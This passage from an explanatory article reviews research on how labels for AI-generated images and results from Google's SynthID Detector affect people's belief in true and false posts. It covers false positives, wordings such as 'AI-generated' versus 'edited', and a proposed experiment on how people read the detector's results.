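A positive result may instead lead people to doubt something true. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, labels reduced belief in true claims with AI images more than they helped people reject false ones. One of the true posts was about Lady Gaga appearing in the second season of *Wednesday*. The label correctly marked the picture as AI-generated, which had no bearing on whether she would appear.

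Overall, participants who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference only just reached statistical significance. The result also depends on the mix of posts, and the same labels would do more good than harm on a platform where nearly every AI image accompanied a false claim.

Most other studies also found that labels reduce belief in true content. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labels lowered belief in political posts even when their claims were true. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain and found that labels lowered belief in headlines, even true ones, whether a human or AI had written them. *It Works When It Works* is the exception and found that labels did not affect whether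 people thought political images were truthful.

The effect on false content is less consistent. The Debrief describes an experiment with more than 400 participants in which an AI label on science posts made misinformation seem more credible and correct information less credible. The larger studies of misleading images suggest the opposite effect, so this result may be specific to science posts.

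A false positive could also damage the reputation of whoever published the picture. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a news agency photograph or a similar AI image. Many thought the real photograph was AI-made. This belief cut both demand for the outlet's newsletter and ratings of its quality by about 10 percentage points. Labels did little to correct people who were wrong about an image's origin. If the detector flags a politician's real photograph as AI-made, the politician may therefore find it hard to convince people that it is real.

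### "AI-generated" and "edited"

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) tested different label wordings in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. In the second experiment, with 4,356 participants, some labels described the image as "generated using artificial intelligence" and others as "edited or digitally altered". Some also warned that the image could mislead people. A control group saw no label.

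Participants later rated how much they believed the post's claim and how credible they found the image, both on five-point scales. The table shows the average effect of each wording in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's ratings vary.

| Measure | "Generated using artificial intelligence" | "Edited or digitally altered" |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim | −0.18 | −0.12 |
| Credibility of the image | −0.23 | −0.24 |

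These effects are small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a drop of 0.2 standard deviations would move an average rating to about the 42nd percentile of ratings from people who saw no label.

The labels "AI-generated" and "altered" reduced an image's credibility by almost the same amount. But participants seem to have noticed the difference in meaning, because they rated "AI-generated" 0.30 standard deviations more helpful for understanding how the image was made.

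This suggests that a more exact answer from SynthID Detector, such as "edited with AI", would improve people's understanding more than it would restore their trust in a real photograph. The experiment can't confirm this, because every image in it was misleading and the "edited" label didn't mention AI. People might be more forgiving of a family photograph with a small retouch.

None of these experiments tested the site's combined phrase, "made or edited", and some readers may remember only "made". Altay and Gilardi found that people distrust headlines labelled "AI-generated" partly because they assume that AI did all the work. Google DeepMind shortens the phrase on its product page, where it invites people to check whether a file "was made with AI".

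Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that Meta replaced its "Made with AI" label with "AI Info" after users complained that it had falsely flagged their pictures. The new label is less accusatory but also less informative.

In both experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, the "AI-generated" label alone had no significant effect on participants' willingness to share, like or comment on the post. So even if a positive result from the detector persuades people that a picture is fake, it may not do much to slow the picture's spread.

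### How using a detector differs

Platforms show labels to everyone who scrolls past a post, and some people don't notice them. Several participants in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues admitted they had missed the label at first. Someone who uploads a file to SynthID Detector is waiting for the answer, so the result may affect them more than a label would.

A negative result could also well be more reassuring than a missing label. A visitor to the site has asked about a particular file and received an explicit answer, while someone who sees an unlabelled picture may not think about AI at all. However, the negative result comes with a warning that an unlabelled post lacks.

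Visitors usually suspect already that a picture is AI-made. A negative result makes that less likely, so some reassurance is justified, but people may be reassured much more than the result warrants. The label experiments can't show whether this happens, because they didn't compare people's beliefs with the chance that a particular result was right.

The forger in iMagazine's example would mainly be trying to convince people who never visit the site, and Google's reply is weakest for them. They would see a screenshot of the result, which the forger could crop to remove the warning. If they checked the file themselves, they would see the warning, but they would also get the same negative result, so the check wouldn't expose the trick. Most people who come across a post are unlikely to check the file.

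There seems to be no published experiment on how people interpret a watermark detector's results. The nearest evidence is an earlier study of provenance indicators similar to C2PA's. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that its participants confused the credibility of the indicators with that of the media.

Researchers could fill the gap by adapting an experiment from *UnexpectedParrots* (2026). Participants imagine a platform that labels AI content automatically, and some are told that the system can miss AI content and mislabel human work. Everyone then judges the same four posts. A version for SynthID Detector could show people a "not detected" result, with or without Google's warning, and ask them how likely it is that AI made the picture. Another group should see only a cropped screenshot of the result in someone else's post.
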